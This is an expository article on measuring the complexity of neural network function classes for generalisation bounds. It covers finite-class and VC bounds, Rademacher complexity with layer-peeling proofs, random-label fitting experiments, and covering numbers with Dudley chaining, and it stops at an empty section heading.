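# Measuring the complexity of neural network function classes: Rademacher complexity, covering numbers and RKHS embeddings

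## What a generalisation bound has to measure

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Most bounds depend on the size, or complexity, of the set of functions that training could have produced. The larger this set is, the more easily training can fit noise in the data, and with a huge set it can fit almost anything.

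For neural networks, the size of the function class is hard to compute, and the computed values are often too large to be useful. The standard measures are Rademacher complexity and covering numbers. A less direct method places the networks inside a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions in which every function has a length. All of these are meant to improve on the crudest measure, which is the number of functions in the class.

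### Loss, risk and the gap

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y) drawn from an unknown probability distribution. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and y is the label that a model should predict from it. A loss function scores each prediction, and here every loss lies between 0 and 1. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

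A function f then has two averages attached to it. Its expected risk L(f) is its expected loss on a fresh pair from the distribution. Its training risk is its average loss on the n training examples:

L̂(f) = (1/n) · [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n].

We can compute L̂(f) from the data, but not L(f), because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap of f is L(f) − L̂(f). A classifier that gets 2% of its training examples and 9% of new ones wrong has a gap of 0.07.

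Everything below assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. The guarantee holds even if that distribution leaves out some kinds of input. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of someone who wants to predict the quality of coffee but never buys any that costs less than a euro. This person cannot learn to rate cheap coffee, but that adds little to the expected risk because cheap coffee will be just as rare in the new data. The guarantee no longer holds if the person's buying habits change, because the new data then come from a different distribution.

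The function class F is the set of all functions that a model can compute as its weights range over their allowed values. Training selects one member of F, usually by minimising the training risk.

### Networks and the size of their weights

A feed-forward network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to each entry of the result, and repeats. With D matrices the network computes

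f(x) = W_D σ(W_{D−1} σ( … σ(W_1 x) … )).

The depth D is the number of matrices. Each entry of an intermediate result is a neuron, and the width m is the largest number of neurons in any intermediate layer. Two common activations in the theory are the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, at each neuron, but the formulas here omit it. A network of depth 2 with 999 inputs, 1,000 neurons and one output has 999,000 + 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights.

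A network's size can be described by the number of its weights or by their magnitude, which theorists measure with two norms. The spectral norm of a matrix W is the most W can stretch a vector, or the largest length of Wx over all x of length 1. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm, and it can be much larger for wide layers. The m × m identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √m.

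These norms limit how large a network's output can be. ReLU never lengthens a vector, so only the matrices can. If every input has length at most 1 and every matrix has spectral norm at most Λ, the output of a depth-D network has length at most Λ^D. For Λ = 2 and D = 10 that limit is 1,024, and for Λ = 1 it is 1 at any depth. Theorems differ in which norm they bound by Λ, and the choice matters a good deal.

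### One function fixed in advance

Suppose that someone writes down a single function f before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is L(f), and L̂(f) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, gives for every t > 0

P( |L(f) − L̂(f)| > t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

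|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the limit is about 0.014. It is the same for any f chosen without using the examples, whether f is a network with a billion weights or a rule that always answers "cat".

This is also why a held-out test set works: the network is fixed before it is evaluated on the test examples. Someone who only wants to know a finished model's error therefore doesn't need generalisation theory, as Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* acknowledges. That text describes the theory's purpose as explaining which architectures, algorithms and data lead to a small gap.

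### A function chosen after seeing the data

The argument fails for the trained function f̂ because f̂ depends on all n examples. Its losses on those examples are therefore no longer independent of one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*).

A function can fit its training data perfectly and still predict no better than chance on unobserved cases. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, imagines a university with 2n students, where the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. The class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. After n random draws from the student list, some function in the class fits all the observed birthdays, so its training risk is 0. But at least half of the students remain unobserved, and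 the function is wrong about each of them with probability ½, so its expected risk is at least ½ · ½ = ¼. The example works for every n, so a large sample does not by itself rule out the problem.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each assignment in that class individually. For any given function, only a small fraction of possible training sets are misleading. But the misleading sets differ from function to function, and minimising the training risk tends to select a function for which the actual training set is misleading. For example, if a million functions guess the labels of 20 training examples by independent coin flips, any one function gets all 20 right with probability 2^(−20), slightly less than one in a million. The chance that at least one of them does is about 61%.

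The usual repair is to control every function in the class at the same time. The uniform deviation of F is the largest difference between expected and training risk over the whole class:

U(F) = sup over f in F of |L(f) − L̂(f)|,

where "sup" is the version of "maximum" that also makes sense for infinite sets. The trained function is a member of F, whichever member it happens to be, so its gap is at most U(F). Nothing about the training algorithm enters the argument.

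A small uniform deviation has a second consequence. Let f̂ minimise the training risk and let f* be the function in F with the lowest expected risk. Then

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + U(F) ≤ L̂(f*) + U(F) ≤ L(f*) + 2U(F).

The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training risk in the class. So training finds a function whose expected risk is within 2U(F) of the lowest in the class.

### The finite-class bound

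When F contains finitely many functions f_1, …, f_N, elementary probability is enough to bound U(F). Let A_j be the event that the training set misleads about f_j by more than t, meaning that |L(f_j) − L̂(f_j)| > t. Each f_j is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it and P(A_j) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²). The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

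P( U(F) > t ) = P( A_1 or … or A_N ) ≤ 2N e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives the theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

U(F) ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

This bound differs from the bound for a single function only by the term ln N, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes to searching over the class. The term increases the bound only modestly. For a million functions, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ln N + ln(2/δ) is ln(40,000,000) ≈ 17.5, and the bound is √(17.5/20,000) ≈ 0.03, about twice the 0.014 for a single function. A trillion functions would raise it to 0.04.

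The same theorem applies to networks, at least on paper. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the class of networks that it can represent is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the discretization trick. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings, and ln N is at most 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. With n = 50,000 training examples the bound becomes

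√( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 15.

The loss cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 15 on the gap holds for every network, including one that has learned nothing. Such a bound is called vacuous, though papers define the word slightly differently. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) puts the threshold at the largest value the loss can take, while *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) puts it lower, at the loss of random guessing. On a task with two equally common labels, a bound of 0.6 on the error rate would be vacuous only by the second definition.

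Coarser weights do not rescue the calculation. For the same million weights and 95% confidence:

| Bits per weight | Bound on the gap, n = 50,000 | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 35 million |
| 8 | 7.4 | 277 million |
| 32 | 15 | 1.1 billion |
| 64 | 21 | 2.2 billion |

A network with a million weights is small by current standards. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte image classifier. By this calculation, it takes about 28 billion examples to guarantee, even with only 50% confidence, that the trained network's accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best in the class.

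Zhao proves a sharper version of the theorem for a trained function that makes no errors on its training set. The function's expected risk is then at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root. Dropping the square root helps only when the quantity under it is already small. For a million functions and n = 10,000, the new bound is about 0.0017, but for the 32-bit network it is 444.

### Where the count goes wrong

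In the table, going from 32 to 64 bits per weight raises the bound from 15 to 21, although the additional functions are almost indistinguishable from the old ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David acknowledge this dependence on the machine's number format as a defect of the trick. It arises because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities as though the training sets that give misleading error estimates were different for each function. But if two networks differ by 0.00001 in one weight, a training set that gives a misleading estimate for one will nearly always do so for the other.

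Exact duplicates account for little of the excess. Reordering the 1,000 neurons of the depth-2 network above leaves its function unchanged, up to rounding, so the count includes each function up to 1,000! times. Dividing by 1,000! lowers ln N, which is about 22 million, by only about 5,900. Most of the excess comes from near-duplicates. If both of that network's matrices have spectral norm at most 0.01, for example, every output lies within 0.0001 of zero. The class then holds a single function for most purposes, but the number of weight settings is still enormous.

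Counting weights is no better a guide than counting functions, and it can err in the opposite direction by underestimating the complexity of a class. The functions that output the sign of sin(ax) have one adjustable number, a. Yet one can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points by choosing the right value of a, which may have to be large.

For classifiers, an older remedy is to count only the distinct ways the class can label a finite set of points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension k is the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2^k ways. An infinite class with finite k produces at most (en/k)^k labelings of n points once n exceeds k, where e ≈ 2.718, and the logarithm of this upper bound can replace ln N. The resulting generalisation bound applies to infinite classes and does not depend on the number format, but it is still not useful for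 large networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) observed in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the bound is vacuous until the examples outnumber the weights. They estimated that 72 neurons in the first layer are already enough to make it vacuous on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

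Another amendment keeps the finite class but weights its members. Before seeing the data, one assigns each function f a probability P(f), and the term ln N becomes ln(1/P(f)). If P is uniform, this is the original theorem. If P is higher for functions with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses well gets a far smaller bound than the class as a whole. Lotfi and colleagues used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, at sizes above 800 million parameters. However, they measured the description length of a single trained network, and they had to train the networks in a specially compressible form to make it short.

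Measures of the whole class have to get a smaller bound from something else, and the obvious candidate is a limit on the magnitude of the weights. Such a limit is hardly optional, because according to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), the classical bounds from covering numbers and Rademacher complexity also explode when a large number of weights may take any real values. With a limit such as Λ in place, the class can be measured by how well it can match random signs attached to the training points, or by how few functions suffice to approximate all the others. Either measure could replace ln N. The difficulty is to find one that stays finite for an infinite class, shrinks when Λ does, and can still be computed for a network with many layers.

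## Rademacher complexity and why it is hard to compute for a network

Rademacher complexity measures a class by how well its best member can match pure noise. Attach to each training input x_i a random sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of everything else. The signs have nothing to do with the inputs, so a function that matches them has only fitted noise. For a class F of functions with real outputs, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

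R̂(F) = E_s [ sup over f in F of (1/n) · (s_1 f(x_1) + … + s_n f(x_n)) ],

where E_s is the average over all 2^n patterns of signs. The supremum is inside the average, so each pattern can have its own best function. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) credits two pairs of authors, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, and Bartlett and Mendelson, with bringing the measure into machine learning.

A class with one function has complexity 0, because on average the function agrees with the random signs as often as it disagrees. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the maximum complexity is 1, and a class reaches it if it can produce every pattern of signs on the n inputs. Seldin's class of all birthday assignments can produce every pattern whenever the sampled students are distinct. A class with only the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity about 0.8/√n, or 0.0036 for n = 50,000.

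For N functions with outputs between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma gives R̂(F) ≤ √(2 ln N / n), so Rademacher complexity is never a much worse measure than the number of functions. It can be much better, because near-duplicates add almost nothing to it. If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.00001, their correlations with the random signs also differ by at most 0.00001, so including both networks hardly changes the supremum. Storing each weight with more bits therefore hardly affects the complexity of networks with small weights.

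### From random signs to the uniform deviation

The link to generalisation is a short argument called symmetrisation. It applies to the class of losses, written ℓ∘F, which contains for each f the function that takes an example z = (x, y) to the loss ℓ_f(z) of f on it. The claim is that, on average over training sets,

E sup over f of [L(f) − L̂(f)] ≤ 2 · E R̂(ℓ∘F).

First, imagine a second "ghost" sample of n fresh examples z_1′, …, z_n′, on which f has average loss L̂′(f). The expected value of L̂′(f) is L(f). Since the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema,

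E sup [L(f) − L̂(f)] ≤ E sup [L̂′(f) − L̂(f)] = E sup (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ_f(z_i′) − ℓ_f(z_i)].

Next, z_3 and z_3′ come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged but reverses the sign of the third term in the sum. The same holds for any set of swaps, so we can multiply each term by a random sign s_i without changing the expectation. Finally, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expectation is at most the sum of two parts, one for the ghost sample and one for the real sample. Each part equals E R̂(ℓ∘F), which gives the factor of 2.

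*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets the signs as a random split of the training set into a fictitious training half and a fictitious test half. The complexity then measures how far apart the losses on the two halves can be.

This is a statement about averages, but replacing one training example changes the supremum by at most 1/n, so its value for a particular training set is usually close to its mean. The same is true of R̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

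L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.018. Swapping the roles of the two samples bounds the deviation in the other direction.

Rademacher complexity also gives a lower bound on the expected uniform deviation. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state this bound for a version of the definition that takes the absolute value of the sum. The expected uniform deviation is at least half of that complexity minus √(ln 2 / 2n), a term equal to 0.0026 for n = 50,000. So if the losses of a class have a large Rademacher complexity, its expected uniform deviation is also large.

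### Removing the loss function

It is easier to analyse a network's outputs than its losses. The contraction inequality connects the two. A function φ is ρ-Lipschitz if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ ρ|a − b| for all a and b, meaning that its slope never exceeds ρ in size. For such a φ,

R̂(φ∘F) ≤ ρ · R̂(F).

To see why for ρ = 1, fix every sign except the last, and write A(f) for the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over the two values of s_n gives

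½ · sup over f and g of [ A(f) + A(g) + φ(f(x_n)) − φ(g(x_n)) ].

The difference of the two φ terms is at most |f(x_n) − g(x_n)|. Swapping f and g leaves the rest of the expression unchanged, so we can order them to make f(x_n) − g(x_n) nonnegative and drop the absolute value. This gives the original expression without φ in its last term. Repeating the step for each example removes φ everywhere. The proof still works if φ differs from one example to the next, so φ can depend on the label.

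Combining the two results gives the bound in Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks*, where 2ρR̂(F) replaces 2R̂(ℓ∘F) for a ρ-Lipschitz loss with values between 0 and 1. The 0–1 loss jumps, so it is not Lipschitz. This does not matter for classifiers that output only +1 or −1, because the loss equals (1 − y f(x))/2 and R̂(ℓ∘F) is half of R̂(F). For real outputs, the usual substitute is a margin loss, which is 1 when the output has the wrong sign, falls linearly to 0 as y f(x) rises from 0 to a chosen margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is Lipschitz with ρ = 1/γ.

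### Linear functions

For linear functions we can work out the supremum exactly. Let F contain the functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ. The signed sum is then w · (s_1x_1 + … + s_nx_n), and the best w of length Λ points in the same direction as the vector in brackets. Hence

R̂(F) = (Λ/n) · E ‖s_1x_1 + … + s_nx_n‖.

The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives terms s_i s_j (x_i·x_j). When i ≠ j, the product s_i s_j is as often −1 as +1, so these terms average to zero and only ‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_n‖² remains. With inputs of length at most 1, that sum is at most n, and

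R̂(F) ≤ Λ√n / n = Λ/√n.

If the inputs are orthonormal, this is an equality. For Λ = 1 and n = 50,000, the value is 0.0045.

The bound does not depend on the input dimension d, so it is the same for linear functions of a million pixels as for linear functions of ten, given the same limits on the Euclidean length of the inputs and weights. With other measures of length, the bound can depend on d, though only weakly. *Machine Learning Theory* (Ma, Lin and Wang, 2021) gives a bound of Λ√(2 ln(2d)/n) when Λ limits the sum of the absolute weights and each input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value. The derivation for Euclidean length also works when x is replaced by a vector of infinitely many features, so it also bounds the Rademacher complexity of RKHS balls.

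### Why the definition gives no procedure for networks

Networks have no such formula for the best weights. We could try to estimate R̂(F) by drawing random signs and training a network to match them.

The average over signs is the easier part of the computation. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* notes that an exact value takes 2^n minimisations, but random sampling avoids this, and for large n a single draw of the signs usually gives a close estimate. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, flipping one sign changes the supremum by at most 2/n. By a standard concentration inequality, the supremum for a single draw is therefore within √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of R̂(F) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.012.

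The supremum in Rademacher complexity is hard to compute. A network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so training can stop at weights that no small change improves but that are far from the best. Finding the best weights can also be NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for all instances of the problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising squared error, even approximately, is NP-hard for a single ReLU neuron. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) showed that finding the exact optimum for two-layer networks remains NP-hard even when the input dimension is fixed. They grant that approximate optima are arguably often good enough in practice.

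These theorems concern worst-case data, and real images may be easier. But even when training finds the best network, its output doesn't show that no better one exists. If a trained network reaches a correlation of 0.3 with the signs, the supremum is at least 0.3, but it could be 0.31 or 0.9. Training therefore gives only a lower bound on the supremum, while a generalisation bound requires an upper bound.

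In *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020), self-adaptive training, which gradually mixes the model's own predictions into the training labels, failed to fit random labels on the image collection CIFAR-10. Ordinary training of neural networks does fit them, so the class can fit random labels far better than self-adaptive training does. The poor fit is therefore a property of the training method and gives no upper bound on the complexity of the class.

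### Networks that fit random labels

A lower estimate of the Rademacher complexity gives its exact value if the estimate reaches the largest possible value. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that this happens for common image classifiers. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained five networks on these labels, using stochastic gradient descent with the same settings as for the true labels. Two were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet. A third was the same Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales intermediate values during training, and the other two were fully connected.

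| Network | Weights | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels | Test error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 90.2% | 14.3% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 0% | 89.9% | 18.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.18% | 90.1% | 23.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 0% | 89.5% | 47.6% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 0.66% | 89.4% | 49.5% |

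The runs in the table used no weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and no random cropping. Training took longer on random labels than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels.

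Assigning +1 to five of the ten categories and −1 to the other five turns random labels into random signs. Even the network with the highest training error in the table then has a correlation of at least 1 − 2 × 0.0066 ≈ 0.987 with the signs, so the Rademacher complexity of each of these classes is close to 1. For the 0–1 loss, the bound on the error rate becomes the training error plus about 1, which is vacuous.

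A sharper analysis of the same class could not avoid this. The small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points after training on true labels and 90 after training on random ones. Both trained networks belong to the same class, so a bound on the worst gap in the class has to allow for the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. They project the inputs onto a line, where they land at n different points, and give each of n neurons a threshold just below one of those points. The matrix of neuron outputs is then triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so output weights exist for any choice of labels. For cropped CIFAR-10 images with d = 2,352, about 102,000 weights are enough. Because the weights can be arbitrarily large and doubling the output weights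 doubles R̂, the complexity of such a class is infinite if we measure the real outputs instead of their signs.

The experiments are less conclusive about classes with a norm limit. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet did not converge. The penalty may have made AlexNet's class too small to fit the labels, or training may simply have missed a solution.

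In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) looked for the same capacity in networks trained on correct labels. They gave every ImageNet photograph an extra random label and trained a single added layer to predict it from the features of a vision transformer, without letting the random labels affect those features. By the end of training, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Becker and colleagues treat this accuracy as an empirical estimate of Rademacher complexity, but it too comes from training and so cannot serve as an upper bound.

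### Peeling off one layer at a time

An upper bound on the Rademacher complexity requires a proof. The standard method starts from the linear case, where the bound is Λ/√n, and works out how much each further layer can increase it. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) applies this method to ReLU networks under a family of norms. In the simplest case, each of the D weight matrices has Frobenius norm at most Λ.

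Write the network as W_D σ(W_{D−1} g(x)), where g(x) is whatever the lower layers compute. The output is a single number, so W_D is a single row of weights. By the argument for linear functions,

sup over W_D of Σ_i s_i W_D σ(W_{D−1} g(x_i)) = Λ · ‖ Σ_i s_i σ(W_{D−1} g(x_i)) ‖.

The vector on the right has one entry for each neuron in the layer. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for c ≥ 0, we can take the length of each neuron's weight row outside the activation. The squared length of the vector is then a sum over neurons, in which the squared length of each row multiplies a quantity that depends only on the row's direction. The squared row lengths add up to at most Λ², so the maximum occurs when one neuron has all the weight and the others have none. This is why the width m drops out of the result. What remains is

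Λ² · sup over unit vectors u of | Σ_i s_i σ(u·g(x_i)) |.

The last step is to remove σ by contraction. ReLU has slope at most 1, so contraction would add no extra factor if there were no absolute value. The absolute value introduces a factor of 2, because |z| is the larger of z and −z, so the supremum of |z| is at most the supremum of z plus the supremum of −z. These two suprema have the same average because random signs are symmetric, and contraction applies to each without an extra factor. Once σ is removed, the sum is at most ‖Σ_i s_i g(x_i)‖, and the argument repeats one layer down.

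Each layer below the top therefore contributes a factor of 2Λ, and the inputs contribute at most √n as before. A network of depth D has D − 1 activations, which gives

R̂(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) Λ^D / √n.

Later papers often round this up to (2Λ)^D/√n. The doubling is there even when Λ = 1 and no output can exceed 1, so it does not reflect growth in the network's outputs. Neyshabur and colleagues show that it disappears for activations with σ(−t) = −σ(t), a symmetry ReLU lacks, if the limit applies to the sum of absolute weights into each neuron. With such an activation, flipping the sign of a neuron's weights flips the sign of its output, so the absolute value makes no difference.

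### Moving the factor inside a logarithm

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to keep the doubling at each layer but make it nearly harmless. They take an exponential before peeling and a logarithm afterwards. Let X be the supremum of the signed sum, so that n·R̂(F) = E X. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n·R̂(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln E e^(λX).

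Peeling works inside the exponential too. The absolute value now costs a factor of 2 because e^(λ|z|) ≤ e^(λz) + e^(−λz), but that factor multiplies the whole expectation instead of the quantity in the exponent. After all the layers have gone,

n·R̂(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln( 2^D · E e^(λZ) ), where Z = Λ^D ‖s_1x_1 + … + s_nx_n‖.

The logarithm turns 2^D into the separate term D ln 2 / λ. The mean of Z is at most Λ^D√n, by the calculation for linear functions. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2Λ^D, which limits how much its fluctuations can add to λΛ^(2D)n/2. Hence

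n·R̂(F) ≤ D ln 2 / λ + λΛ^(2D) n/2 + Λ^D √n.

A small λ makes the first term large, and a large λ makes the second term large. The best choice is λ = √(2D ln 2)/(Λ^D√n), and it gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

R̂(F) ≤ ( √(2D ln 2) + 1 ) · Λ^D / √n.

The theorem requires real-valued networks of depth D, inputs of length at most 1, and weight matrices of Frobenius norm at most Λ. If the norm limits differ between layers, their product replaces Λ^D. The activation must act on each entry separately, have slope at most 1, and satisfy σ(ct) = cσ(t) for c ≥ 0. ReLU meets these conditions, unlike the sigmoid. The width and the input dimension can be anything.

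The new bound is smaller than 2^(D−1)Λ^D/√n for depths of 3 or more. Golowich and colleagues also remove the dependence on D entirely under further assumptions on the norms, but the resulting bound shrinks more slowly as n grows. The √D version is still a reference point for newer work such as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025).

### A network of depth 10

With D = 10 and n = 50,000, √n is about 224 and √(2D ln 2) + 1 is about 4.72. The upper limits on R̂(F) are then:

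| Upper limit | Λ = 1 | Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible output, Λ^D | 1 | 1,024 |
| Older bound, (2Λ)^D/√n | 4.6 | 4,700 |
| Newer bound, (√(2D ln 2) + 1)Λ^D/√n | 0.02 | 22 |

The bound in the first row requires no theory, because an average of signed outputs cannot exceed the largest output. The older bound is larger than this in both columns and stays larger until n exceeds 4^10, about a million. The newer bound is 47 times smaller than the largest output.

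A complexity of 22 gives a useful bound on the error rate only if the margin γ is large, because the bound contains the term 2R̂(F)/γ. With Λ = 2, that term is below 1 only for margins above 43. Such margins are possible, since outputs can in principle reach 1,024. If a network classified every training example with a margin of 100, the bound would guarantee an error rate of at most 0.45.

Networks limited to Λ = 1, which gives the much better value of 0.02, can do very little. Suppose that each of the nine matrices below the top stretches two directions equally and sends all others to zero. A Frobenius norm of 1 then means a spectral norm of 1/√2, so no output of the network can exceed (1/√2)^9 ≈ 0.044. Even if every training example had that margin, the bound would guarantee only an error rate below about 0.97. Golowich and colleagues prove more generally that if the product of the Frobenius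 norms is bounded and the network still computes something non-trivial, at least one of its matrices must be close to rank 1, meaning that it passes on little more than a single direction.

Wide layers make the remaining factor Λ^D much larger. For example, a network of nine 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrices followed by a single row of Euclidean norm 1 never outputs more than 1. But each identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of √1000 ≈ 31.6, so the smallest class of this kind that contains the network has a bound of about 670 billion. Some product of norms is generally unavoidable, but they need not be Frobenius norms. Every matrix in this example has a spectral norm of 1. Bartlett and colleagues describe a bound based on the product of spectral norms, with a correction for each layer. It is smaller than the √D bound unless the spectral and Frobenius norms are nearly equal in every layer. Its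 proof uses covering numbers instead of peeling.

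## Covering numbers and two ways to cover a network

An ε-cover of a class F is a finite set of functions, called centres, such that every member of F lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(F, ε) is the size of the smallest such set, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Both grow as ε shrinks. For example, covering the interval [−b, b] takes ⌈b/ε⌉ centres, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, because each centre covers an interval of length 2ε. For vectors of P numbers from [−b, b], with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, ⌈b/ε⌉^P centres are enough, so the entropy is at most P ln⌈b/ε⌉.

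The covering number of a function class depends on how we measure the distance between functions. The sup norm takes the largest difference |f(x) − g(x)| over all allowed inputs, while the data distance takes the root mean square of the differences at the n training inputs. A cover in the sup norm is also a cover on the data, but a cover on the data can be far smaller. Take again the functions that output the sign of sin(ax). Any two with different positive values of a differ by 2 at some input, so for ε below 1 no finite list covers them in the sup norm. On n training inputs, these functions produce at most 2^n sign patterns, so a list of 2^n functions covers them for every ε.

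### From a cover to a generalisation bound

A sup-norm cover extends the finite-class theorem to infinite classes. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is ρ-Lipschitz in the model's output. If f lies within ε of a centre g, its expected risk differs from that of g by at most ρε, and so does its training risk. The gap of f is therefore at most the gap of g plus 2ρε. The union bound controls the gaps of all the centres at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

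U(F) ≤ √( (ln N(F, ε) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + 2ρε.

Petersen and Zech prove a theorem of this form in which ε shrinks as a power of n, for example as 1/√n. Storing the weights with more bits no longer matters, because networks closer together than ε can share a centre.

This argument doesn't work for a cover on the data. Its centres depend on the training inputs, and Hoeffding's inequality needs functions chosen in advance. But the empirical Rademacher complexity treats the inputs as fixed, so a data cover can bound that instead. Replacing f by its nearest centre changes its average product with the random signs by at most ε, and Massart's lemma handles the finitely many centres. For outputs between −1 and 1,

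R̂(F) ≤ ε + √( 2 ln N(F, ε) / n ).

### Chaining over many scales

The last bound is loose at small ε because the cover then has very many centres, most of them with close neighbours, and Massart's lemma as used here does not account for this closeness. By a sharper form of the lemma, N functions with root-mean-square size at most r on the data have complexity at most r√(2 ln N / n). Chaining uses the factor r by approximating f through a series of ever finer covers.

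Suppose that F contains the zero function and that all outputs lie between 0 and 1. Take covers at scales 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and let v_k be the centre nearest to f at scale ε_k = 2^(−k). At scale 1 the zero function covers everything, so v_0 = 0 and

f = (v_1 − v_0) + (v_2 − v_1) + … + (v_K − v_(K−1)) + (f − v_K).

Both v_k and v_(k−1) are close to f, so their difference has size at most ε_k + ε_(k−1) = 3ε_k. There are at most N(F, ε_k)² such differences as f varies. The sharper lemma bounds their complexity by 6ε_k √(ln N(F, ε_k)/n). The large counts at fine scales now come with a small factor ε_k. Adding up the scales and replacing the sum by an integral gives Dudley's entropy bound, for every α > 0:

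R̂(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ from α to 1 of √(ln N(F, ε)) dε.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, give a proof with these constants.

How much chaining helps depends on how fast the entropy grows. If ln N(F, ε) = A/ε², the best single scale gives a bound proportional to (A/n)^(1/4), and chaining improves this to √(A/n) times a logarithm. With A = 1 and n = 100 million, the single-scale bound is 0.024 and the chaining bound is 0.011. Below about 1.6 million examples, the constant 12 makes the chaining bound larger than the single-scale one. If the entropy grows only like ln(1/ε), chaining improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

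### Two dimensions that ignore scale

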